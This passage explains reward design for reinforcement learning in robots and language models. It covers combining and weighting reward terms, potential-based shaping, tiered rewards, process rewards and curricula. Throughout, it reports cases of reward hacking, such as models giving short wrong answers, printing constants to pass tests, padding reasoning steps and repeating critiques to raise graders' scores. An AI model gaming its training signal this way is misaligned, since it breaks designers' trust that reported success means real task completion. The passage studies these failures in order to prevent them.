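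Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) used a similar technique in robotics. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, they trained a four-legged robot with an arm to walk and move its hand at the same time. They sorted the rewards into three groups, for walking, for the arm and for the timing of footfalls, and gave each group its own network to predict returns. They then standardised the three advantages and added them. They put footfall timing in a separate group because its rewards were sparser than the others. In simulation, the hand's average position error was 1.8 centimetres when the robot stood still, against 3.9 to 5.8 for four other controllers. Those controllers differ from the new one in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate networks contributed.

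Standardising each term separately overrides the trade-offs the designer set between terms. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a term by a positive constant no longer changes which of two answers gets the higher advantage. This is convenient when a term's scale is arbitrary, but it also means that a weight has no effect unless the designer applies it after standardising, as Liu and colleagues do. Also, if eight answers differ only trivially in readability, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes those differences count as much as large ones.

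### How few terms can be enough

Each new term needs a weight, and each weight interacts with the others, so it makes sense to begin with few. Rewards for teaching humanoid robots to walk have often had 20 terms or more, including detailed rules for posture, joint positions and foot placement. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten. The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and rate of turn. Others reward it for lifting its feet to a target height and staying upright from one step to the next. The rest penalise extreme poses, crossed or badly angled feet, a tilting torso and abrupt changes in the motor commands.

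With this reward, two humanoid robots learned to walk on rough ground in simulation, despite regular pushes, in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The researchers also ran the trained policies on the physical robots. They added a term only when they found it necessary. They say long rewards are hard to tune and tend to make training brittle, and that a short one lets them try many settings quickly. Nearly the same terms worked for both robots and for three learning algorithms.

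This is good evidence that a short reward can be enough for walking, but not that it is better than a long one, because the paper reports no comparison with a 20-term reward under the same conditions. Other parts of the training setup also did some of what extra reward terms might have done. An attempt ended as soon as any part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground, the training data included mirror-image copies to encourage a symmetrical walk, and the penalties started small and grew during training.

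*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known minimal reward for a language model. DeepSeek used GRPO to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, to reason, with an equally weighted sum of two rewards. One checked the final answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or ran the model's program against test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

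DeepSeek said it didn't use a learned reward model on reasoning tasks because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described using rules to check answers wherever possible and a learned model for the rest.

DeepSeek needed more than these two terms for R1. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a term for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance in tests, but DeepSeek kept the term because it made the output easier to read. R1 also needed to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which no simple rule can check, so DeepSeek did use learned reward models there. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps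 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Later work has moved further from pure rules. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, agrees that a minimal reward leaves little room for hacking, but notes that rules fail in unusual cases and that ByteDance had turned to language models to check answers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) describes rewards for language models as a mixture of rules, automatic evaluators and learned models.

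It is also unclear whether R1-Zero needed its second term, the format reward. According to the survey, this reward reached its maximum within about 60 steps in one reproduction, and nobody had done a rigorous ablation to establish whether it helped. Once a term reaches its maximum for every answer, it has no variance and no longer affects GRPO's updates, but it can do a lot of damage before then.

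### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan and colleagues recorded such damage while training a model on maths problems. They used three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward, which then fell to zero at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total gives the combined reward for format and length, which rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. This gain of about 0.70 outweighed the loss of 0.17 in accuracy, the most important term.

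The model had learned to give short, tidy, wrong answers. Adding the three rewards together caused the problem. Each was sound on its own, unlike the scale-based reward that the robot exploited by tipping out its parcel. A weighted sum reduces several scores to one number, so very different combinations of scores can produce the same total. With three rewards that are each 0 or 1, there are eight possible combinations but only four possible totals under equal weights.

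| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but badly formatted and too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, but well formatted and short enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct and short enough, but badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Correct, well formatted and short enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

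Under equal weights, a wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted scores twice as much as a correct answer that is neither. The ideal answer still scores highest, but training may not find it, because the model can control length and format more easily than correctness. Suppose that careful reasoning solves a problem 30% of the time and finishes within the limit, in the right format, 80% of the time. It scores 0.3 + (2 × 0.8) = 1.9 on average, while a quick guess in the right format reliably scores at least 2.

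In this experiment, the format reward also favored short answers, as the length reward did. The model could generate at most 3,000 tokens, and an answer cut off at that limit usually lost both rewards, since it was too long and had no closing tag. As short wrong answers became common, fewer groups contained a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, which made recovery harder.

With equal weights, training reduced the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 55.9% to 37.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, while its format score rose from 25.6% to 94.4%. Yuan and colleagues also tried doubling the weight of accuracy relative to the other two terms, using 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Accuracy after training was then 45.9%, higher than with equal weights but still lower than before training. The table suggests that this is partly because, at those weights, a wrong answer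 that satisfies both other terms earns as much as a correct answer that satisfies neither.

The sum wasn't the only cause. With the same three rewards and equal weights, average accuracy ended at 52.5% with Liu and colleagues' separate standardisation and at 54.3% with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict returns. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started out much weaker, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with GRPO and equal weights. These are single training runs, so small differences between them mean little, but a fall of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

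Liu and colleagues saw a milder version with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Their models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered. They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight of correctness at 1 and lowering that of length. The share of answers over the limit hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, but clearly rose at 0.25. Someone who tried only 0.5 could have wrongly concluded that the weight was unimportant.

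### A model with two rewards

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to explain why an easy term can beat a hard one even when the designer gives them equal weight. The model has one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1: a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The policy picks one of three actions. The first earns nothing. The second, called the auxiliary action, always earns the auxiliary reward. The third, called the main action, can earn the main reward but sometimes fails.

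The compatibility of the rewards, $\eta$, is the chance that an action earns both rewards, and it is the same for the main and auxiliary actions. The main task's success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that the main action earns the main reward when it doesn't earn both. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Action | Both rewards | Main reward only | Auxiliary reward only | Neither | Average sum |
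|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary action | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Main action | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The auxiliary action has a higher average reward than the main action, even though it succeeds at the main task only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the main action. With equal weights, success at either task earns the same reward, so the action that never fails at both has the higher average. The difference of 0.09 is the chance that the main action earns nothing.

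Unequal weights can reverse this. Let $w_P$ be the weight of the main reward and $w_A$ that of the auxiliary one. The average rewards are

$$\text{auxiliary action: } \eta(w_P + w_A) + (1-\eta)\,w_A$$

$$\text{main action: } \eta(w_P + w_A) + (1-\eta)\,\rho\, w_P$$

The first part is the same in both. As long as $\eta$ is below 1, the main action therefore has the higher average only if

$$\rho\, w_P > w_A$$

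The condition now depends only on skill, not on compatibility. If the main action succeeds 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight below 90% of the main weight is safe. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the auxiliary weight must be below 20% of the main weight, and at 2%, below 2%. A model near the start of training on hard problems may well succeed only 2% of the time, so a weight that would be safe at the end of training can be unsafe at the beginning. Similarly, a fixed weight that is safe on easy problems can be unsafe on the hardest ones. A designer can at least compare the proposed weights with the starting success rate.

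A higher average doesn't by itself prove that training will reach the auxiliary action, because the policy might start far from it. Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues proves this for GRPO, under some conditions. The rule for combining the two rewards must treat them alike, never give a lower total when either reward increases, and give a higher total for earning one reward than for earning neither. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are also both below 1, the probability of the auxiliary action approaches 1 from every starting policy that gives all three actions some chance.

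The main step in the proof compares the two actions under the same random draws. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the main action earns one only with probability $\rho$. The auxiliary action's total reward is therefore never lower and is sometimes higher. In GRPO, raising an answer's reward never lowers its advantage if the other rewards in the group stay the same, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage under any current policy. The rest of the proof shows that, because of this higher advantage, training eliminates first the action that earns nothing and then the main action.

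Early improvement can be misleading. Li and colleagues computed one case with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The policy started with a 45% chance of choosing the main action, 5% of the auxiliary action and 50% of an action that earns nothing. At first the main action became more likely, because it was much better than earning nothing and the policy sampled it far more often than the auxiliary one. Then the auxiliary action overtook it, reaching a probability of 99% after about 10,200 updates. If the designer valued the main reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary one at 0.1, the policy's true value rose towards 0.83 and then fell to 0.19.

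Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. Someone who values a short answer as much as a correct one should prefer the auxiliary action, since 1.10 is more than 1.01. Li and colleagues define the failure relative to a true reward that favours the main action, and they attribute it to how the rewards are combined, which can cause the failure even when every reward is legitimate. One could equally say that the weights are wrong. Equal weights are a value judgment because they make a short wrong answer worth as much as a long correct one, and few designers would agree with that.

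### Lowering the auxiliary weight

Making the auxiliary weight small enough to fix the exchange rate solves the problem for an algorithm that follows the average reward exactly, and for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The precise condition is $\rho w_P > w_A$. A small weight may not help in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel it. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, none is correct and one is short, as in most groups on hard problems. The short answer has a reward of $w_A$ and the others have 0, so the short answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether $w_A$ is 1 or 0.001.

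Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the main weight, before the auxiliary action wins. Their figures are for groups of eight and rewards that no single answer can earn together ($\eta = 0$).

| Success rate $\rho$ | Following the average reward exactly | GRPO, starting with 85% on the main action | GRPO, starting with 60% on the auxiliary action |
|---|---|---|---|
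| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A limit of 1 means that any auxiliary weight smaller than the main one is safe, and 0 means that even a thousandth of the main weight is too much. GRPO allows a larger auxiliary weight than the simple condition does when the model is skilled, but a far smaller one when it isn't. At a success rate of 0.2, even the policy that starts with 85% probability on the main action ends up choosing the auxiliary action at every weight tested.

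Their experiments with real models support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps. In one setting, the models received the auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, they received it for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so this reward imitated a faulty grader. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

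| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness only | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.7B | 48.1% | 13.8% | 20.2% |
| Short answer | 4B | 63.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 48.1% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Negative answer | 4B | 63.4% | 4.1% | 61.6% |

Giving correctness nine times the weight of the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens, which is only enough for a guess. For the smaller model with the negative-answer reward, lower auxiliary weights delayed the collapse, but at every weight tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly all the answers were negative by the end. Accuracy on a single attempt was then 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone.

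Correctness-only training is the right comparison here. The untrained models solved 14.0% and 7.6% of the problems, and their answers averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many probably hit the limit before reaching a result. This is how a model that only guesses could beat its untrained version.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where the auxiliary reward was for speed. When correctness and running in under 60 milliseconds were weighted equally, the smaller model's success rate was 9.6%, compared with 32.5% when only correctness was rewarded. Many of its programs printed a constant without reading the input. Standardising each reward separately had helped in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Ichihara and colleagues, but it didn't prevent the collapse in any of the maths or programming settings. It corrects for differences in spread, but a short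 wrong answer is still rewarded. Li and colleagues' method, Trust-Anchored Gating, withholds the auxiliary reward unless the answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training.

Using a larger model helped only temporarily. With equal weights and the negative-answer reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed close to the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training. A shorter experiment would have missed the collapse.

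### What the one-step model leaves out

The model explains the direction of these failures better than it predicts their timing. Its success rates are fixed, though training is meant to raise them. It also leaves out what a designer hopes for when adding a brevity reward, which is that the policy learns to earn both rewards by solving the problem in fewer words. Nor does it represent how behavior spreads between prompts. A real language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so a habit of guessing learned on hard problems could spread to easy ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only two rewards with two values each. The theorem also follows the average update, without the random variation of real training.

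The theorem describes the limit of training, which can take a very long time to approach. Under equal weights, the auxiliary action's lead is proportional to $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, so it almost vanishes when the rewards are highly compatible. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a policy that started with a 19% chance of the main action and a 1% chance of the auxiliary action needed about a million updates to reach 99% on the auxiliary one. This may be why R1-Zero could add a format reward at equal weight without visible harm. Putting tags around the reasoning hardly interferes with solving the problem, so a model can easily earn both rewards. The 200-token limit was much harder to reconcile with correctness, because models trained on correctness alone wrote answers averaging more than 300 tokens.

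The model also assumes that the auxiliary reward is easier to learn. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to call tools, with equal weights on correctness and format. Correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing. Liu and colleagues scored correctness over a much wider range than format on the same kind of task, so scale may be part of the explanation. Calling a term auxiliary doesn't show whether it will dominate, so a designer needs to plot each term separately, starting with the first run.

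## Adding rewards for progress without changing the goal

An untrained delivery robot may almost never reach the right door. Reward shaping gives it something to learn from by also rewarding progress toward the door.

Suppose the door is 40 metres away and the robot moves one metre per second. Without discounting, a direct delivery returns 10 − 4 = 6. The designer adds 0.5 for every metre the robot gets closer, but subtracts nothing when it moves away, because it sometimes has to back up. The corridors also form a 20-second loop that brings the robot 10 metres closer to the door and then takes it 10 metres further away. Each lap adds 5 for progress and subtracts 2 for time, a net gain of 3. Going straight to the door now returns 26. Eight laps followed by a delivery in the last second return 50, even though the owner wanted the parcel within two minutes.

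In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the similar example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

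### Charging for lost ground

The remedy is to take back the bonus when the robot retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough guess at how good it is to be there. On a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

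$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot, the potential could be −0.5 times the distance to the door, so that it starts at −20 and reaches 0 on delivery. Without discounting, shaping adds 0.5 to the reward for each metre the robot moves closer to the door and subtracts 0.5 for each metre it moves away. A lap therefore earns nothing from shaping, and the time penalty still subtracts 2.

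The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes one line. Over an attempt that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. For the robot, that amount is 20.

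| Behaviour | Original reward | Bonus for metres gained only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in 40 seconds | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Eight laps, then deliver at 200 seconds | −10 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten laps and no delivery | −20 | 30 | 0 |

Because every policy's return shifts by the same amount, the ranking of all policies stays the same. The original and shaped rewards are therefore unhackable in the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues, even when the agent may act at random. This holds even if the potential is poorly chosen. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to get potentials from a vision language model, since the model's mistakes can't change which policy is best.

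Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of reward added for moves between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know something about the environment.

With discounting, a robot can earn shaping reward without getting closer to the door. If $\gamma$ = 0.99, a robot standing still 40 metres away receives 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 every second, which is more than the time penalty of 0.1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn it, as can standing still, but the discounted total of shaping reward over the whole attempt is the same for every policy, so it gives the robot no reason to loiter instead of going to the door.

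### Where an attempt ends

After the cancelling, the final potential remains, and the agent influences it by where it finishes. If an attempt never ended, this term would shrink to zero, as long as the discount factor was below 1 and the potentials stayed within fixed limits. But most training attempts do end, so the designer has to set the final potential to zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how nonzero potentials at final states can change which state an agent prefers. In its example, the agent starts from a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first gives a total reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the wrong state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds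 10/99, or about 0.1.

A time limit creates the same problem, because any state can be the last. Suppose the delivery robot can't reach the door in time. It can stand still, which returns −20 under the original reward, or push past a trolley and run out of time 20 metres closer to the door, which returns −25. If the potential at the end still depends on distance, pushing past the trolley gains 10 from shaping and returns −15, so shaping has made a pointless collision the better choice. Setting the potential to zero wherever the attempt stops restores the original order, with standing still returning 0 and pushing past returning −5. As Grześ explains, the same location can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it.

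Under this rule, if the only original reward is for success, every failed attempt gets the same undiscounted return, whether it nearly succeeded or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) objects to the rule for this reason, and deliberately gives up the guarantee to have more effect on learning speed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If shaping adds the same amount to every return, it can help only by changing when rewards arrive. A robot that turns the right way down a corridor gets a reward of 0.5 one second later, instead of having to wait for a delivery it may never make. The ideal potential for each state would be the return that the best policy could still achieve from there, though a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the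 1999 theorem, notes that this potential would make learning easy. The best action in each state would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a rougher potential will speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, shaping has the same effect on the updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates. A bad potential therefore acts like bad starting estimates, which the agent has to unlearn. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studied agents that explore by occasionally taking a random action, and found that shaping doesn't change its measure of how efficiently they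 explore. That measure depends only on the total returns of policies, so it can't capture any benefit from earlier rewards.

Details that are irrelevant in theory can matter with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found that adding a constant to every potential measurably improved results. One possible reason is that a constant changes the agent's reward for standing still. If the robot's potential were 20 higher everywhere except at the end, it would get no reward for waiting at the start instead of 0.2 a second.

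Shaping also preserves every fault in the original reward. If the robot can complete a "delivery" by tipping the parcel out near the start, tipping keeps exactly the same advantage under the shaped reward, and shaping may help the robot discover this sooner. Shaping is therefore suitable when the designer trusts the original reward and its only problem is that it is too sparse.

### Treating a means as an end

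Many designers skip the potential and simply add a reward for reaching a subgoal, perhaps believing that a small reward can't do much harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example in which such a reward ruins the result.

The agent moves among three states. The reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the subgoal and a large number, $M$, in the goal. From the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the subgoal, the agent can move to the goal or stay where it is, and the goal always sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the agent to earn the highest average reward per step over unlimited time.

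With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the goal, so it averages 99/102, or 0.97 per step. If the training reward gives $M/20 = 5$ at the subgoal, the fraction that Marklund and colleagues use, this agent averages 1.03, while one that stops at the subgoal gets 5 on every step. Training therefore favours stopping, even though its average under the true reward is −1, the lowest of any policy.

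With these numbers, any extra reward above 100/101, not just 5, gives the agent a higher total reward for stopping. That threshold is less than 1% of the goal's reward. The general theorem covers training rewards that blend the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. For any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, the agent gets stuck at the subgoal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

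Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If the designer adds 5 to the reward when the agent reaches the subgoal and subtracts 5 when it leaves, an agent that stays there receives the 5 only once, and its long-run average reward is still −1.

The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues name two properties that they expect to cause trouble elsewhere. The agent can't visit the highly rewarding states often, and it can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that is valuable only as a step toward them. Delivery fits this description, because each attempt covers one parcel and the robot can wait outside the door for minutes. The grid world of Singh and colleagues fits it less well, because the agents could eat repeatedly and never had to wait long before they could reach the real goal again. A small penalty for thirst improved the result there.

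Reward models learned from human choices can have the same flaw, even if no designer chose to reward subgoals. People tend to prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, but a standard training method treats their choice as a preference for the situation itself. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high on the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

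### Tiered rewards

Potential-based shaping starts from a reward that the designer already trusts. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, offer a guarantee for designers who have only a ranking of states, such as obstacles at the bottom, ordinary background states in the middle and goals at the top. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the attempt. The rewards must satisfy

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

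The middle quantity is the return from wandering among background states forever, so the goal has to be better than that and an obstacle has to be worse.

Giving goals the highest reward and obstacles the lowest can still produce a bad policy. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and −1 for each background step, wandering forever gives a total discounted reward of −10. If falling into lava gives −5, an agent far from the goal may do best by jumping in. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards with this order for a small grid world with lava. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was dominated, meaning that some other policy was always at least as likely to have reached the goal by any given time and no more likely to have hit lava, and was strictly better at some point. They prove that a reward satisfying the inequality never leads to a dominated policy in any environment.

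Subgoals become further tiers. Every reward is then zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the next tier's divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, six tiers might have rewards of −1111.1, −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. One more step in any tier is penalized more than staying in the next tier forever, so the agent has no reason to linger at a subgoal. But the designer can no longer choose how to weigh one outcome against another, such as making 50 seconds of delay as bad as one collision, because moving up a tier outweighs any delay in the tier above.

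In tests, the agents usually learned faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty for every step or with potential-based shaping. In a grid task that Ng and colleagues had used in 1999, where the agent collects four flags in order, shaping did far worse than the plain step penalty when the agent's estimates all started at zero. With discounting, the shaping reward was positive for staying within a tier, just as the robot earned 0.2 for standing still, so the agent had less reason to try anything new. But these comparisons used the tiered reward itself as the potential, and one designed for the task might have done better. Zhou and colleagues say they are not arguing that shaping is ineffective.

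More tiers generally made learning faster, but a four-room maze was an exception among the tasks that used neural networks. Five tiers worked best there, and each further increase slowed learning. The researchers had scaled all rewards to between −1 and 0 to keep training stable, and they suspect this left the upper tiers' rewards too close to zero for the network to distinguish.

### Three terms for a swinging robot

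Robot builders often pay for progress with no guarantee at all, and test which payments they need. Iwata, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 19.6-kilogram robot to swing by its arms from bar to bar. To move a hand to the next bar, the robot must unhook it backwards, pass it under the bars and hook it on from above. The researchers marked this path with five waypoints and rewarded the hand in three ways:

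- a position term, which depends at every step on how close the hand is to the next waypoint and whether it is approaching from the right direction
- a progress term, which pays for the distance the hand has closed since the last step and charges for distance lost
- a success term, which pays once when the hand reaches a waypoint.

They trained the robot in simulation with all eight combinations of the three terms and measured the average number of bars it reached. The robot never learned without the success term, and it also failed with that term alone. It averaged 0.9 bars with success and position and 1.3 with success and progress, but learning was stable only with all three terms.

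Removing any one of the three terms made the result worse, which is good evidence that each one helped. It doesn't show that the three would be enough elsewhere. The full reward had about 20 terms, including a bonus for the number of bars reached and a heavy penalty for falling.

The two guiding terms have different weaknesses. The paper describes the position term as behaving like a potential, but the term rewards the position itself at every step, which gives an agent a reason to linger. The hand did tend to stall where moving closer changed the reward little. The progress term is nearer to what Ng and colleagues proposed because it rewards a difference, but it limits both gains and losses to 0.1 per step. A hand that jerked back by 0.3 would lose 0.1, then gain 0.3 by moving forward again over three steps. The robot doesn't seem to have exploited this, and it may not be able to move that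 fast.

A separate comparison shows that a measure of progress can be misleading. When the position term depended only on distance, the robot often brought its hook up to the bar from below, where it couldn't catch. The robot learned in some runs and got stuck in others. When the term also depended on direction, it learned much more consistently.

### Partial credit for language models

When a language model is trained with basic GRPO, potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero and no discounting leaves a group of wrong answers tied. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping adds the same constant to every answer's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

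Partial credit can break such a tie only by scoring some wrong answers above others, as the partial rewards for FlowFree puzzles did. This changes the goal, so the designer has to believe that the higher-scoring wrong answers are better. A program that passes nine of ten tests may be nearly right, or it may print a constant that satisfies nine easy tests.

A process reward scores each step of the model's reasoning. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to estimate how likely a step is to be correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward for each step as one option. The book attributes strong results in mathematics to step-level supervision, but says a model may learn to write steps that only look plausible. Good labels are also expensive. Yang and colleagues describe labelling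 steps automatically by generating many continuations from each step and checking how often they reach the right answer. They cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

The way in which a designer combines the step scores creates its own loopholes. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents three in reinforcement learning with such scores:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A verdict on the whole solution, with no rule on format | To append further solutions to its answer |
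| 60% for the verdict and 40% for the average step score | To write more and more steps |
| Step scores divided by the number of steps, with no penalty on the step count | To put the whole solution into one step |

Padding a solution with trivial steps can raise its average step score because those steps are easy to get right. If two of a solution's three steps are correct, the average is 0.67. Adding seven steps that restate the problem raises it to 0.9 without fixing the error.

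Adding the step scores instead of averaging them rewards padding even more. Three good steps that score 0.9 each total 2.7, while nine such steps plus one clear mistake that scores 0.1 total 8.2. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues identified this summing as a main cause of hacking with process rewards. Cheng and colleagues substantially reduced the hacking by valuing each point in the reasoning at the lowest score still to come. At the start, the short solution is then worth 0.9 and the padded one 0.1.

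Repetition caused a similar failure in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to judge answers by writing critiques of them. The model was rewarded for correct judgments and received a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. When the process reward was based on how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for a while, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its reward for correct judgments fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

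These results don't show how often process rewards do more harm than good, because researchers tend to describe hacks when explaining a fix. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that process reward models are increasingly used but have had much less scrutiny than models that score whole answers.

Rewarding the change in a score also offers some protection here. If a model estimates the chance of success after every step, the designer can reward each step by how much it raises that estimate. A repeated critique or a restated problem should then receive little reward, and any undeserved gain is cancelled if the estimate later falls. At the end, a checked result has to replace the estimate, or the model being trained will still be rewarded for an answer that only looks right. The training method must also credit each step separately, because adding up the rewards first would leave only the checked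 result.

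## Introducing reward terms in phases during training

A penalty that suits a trained policy can keep an untrained one from learning the task. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants to save energy and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every second the robot moves. For a trained robot that delivers in 40 seconds, this lowers the undiscounted return from 6 to 4, which is still better than the −20 for standing still.

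An untrained robot can only wander. Suppose it sometimes finds the door by luck, after 100 seconds. Without the energy penalty, and ignoring collisions, a wandering attempt returns 0 if it ends in a delivery and −20 if it doesn't, so wandering is never worse than standing still. With the penalty, those returns become −5 and −30, and wandering is better only if more than 40% of attempts end in a delivery. An untrained robot delivers far less often than that, so it learns to stop moving and never finds the door.

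A reward curriculum omits the penalty until the robot has learned to make deliveries. The final reward is the same as before, so the best policy is too, but the schedule changes which policy training is likely to find. Li and colleagues' toy model supports this approach because it shows that an auxiliary weight that is safe late in training can be unsafe at the start.

### The two-stage method

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, worked this out for simulated robots. They sort the reward terms into two groups. The base reward, $r_{\text{base}}$, helps the agent learn the task and can include rewards for progress. The auxiliary reward, $r_{\text{aux}}$, covers how the robot should behave, such as moving smoothly. The agent trains on

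$$r_w = (1-w)\, r_{\text{base}} + w\, r_{\text{aux}}$$

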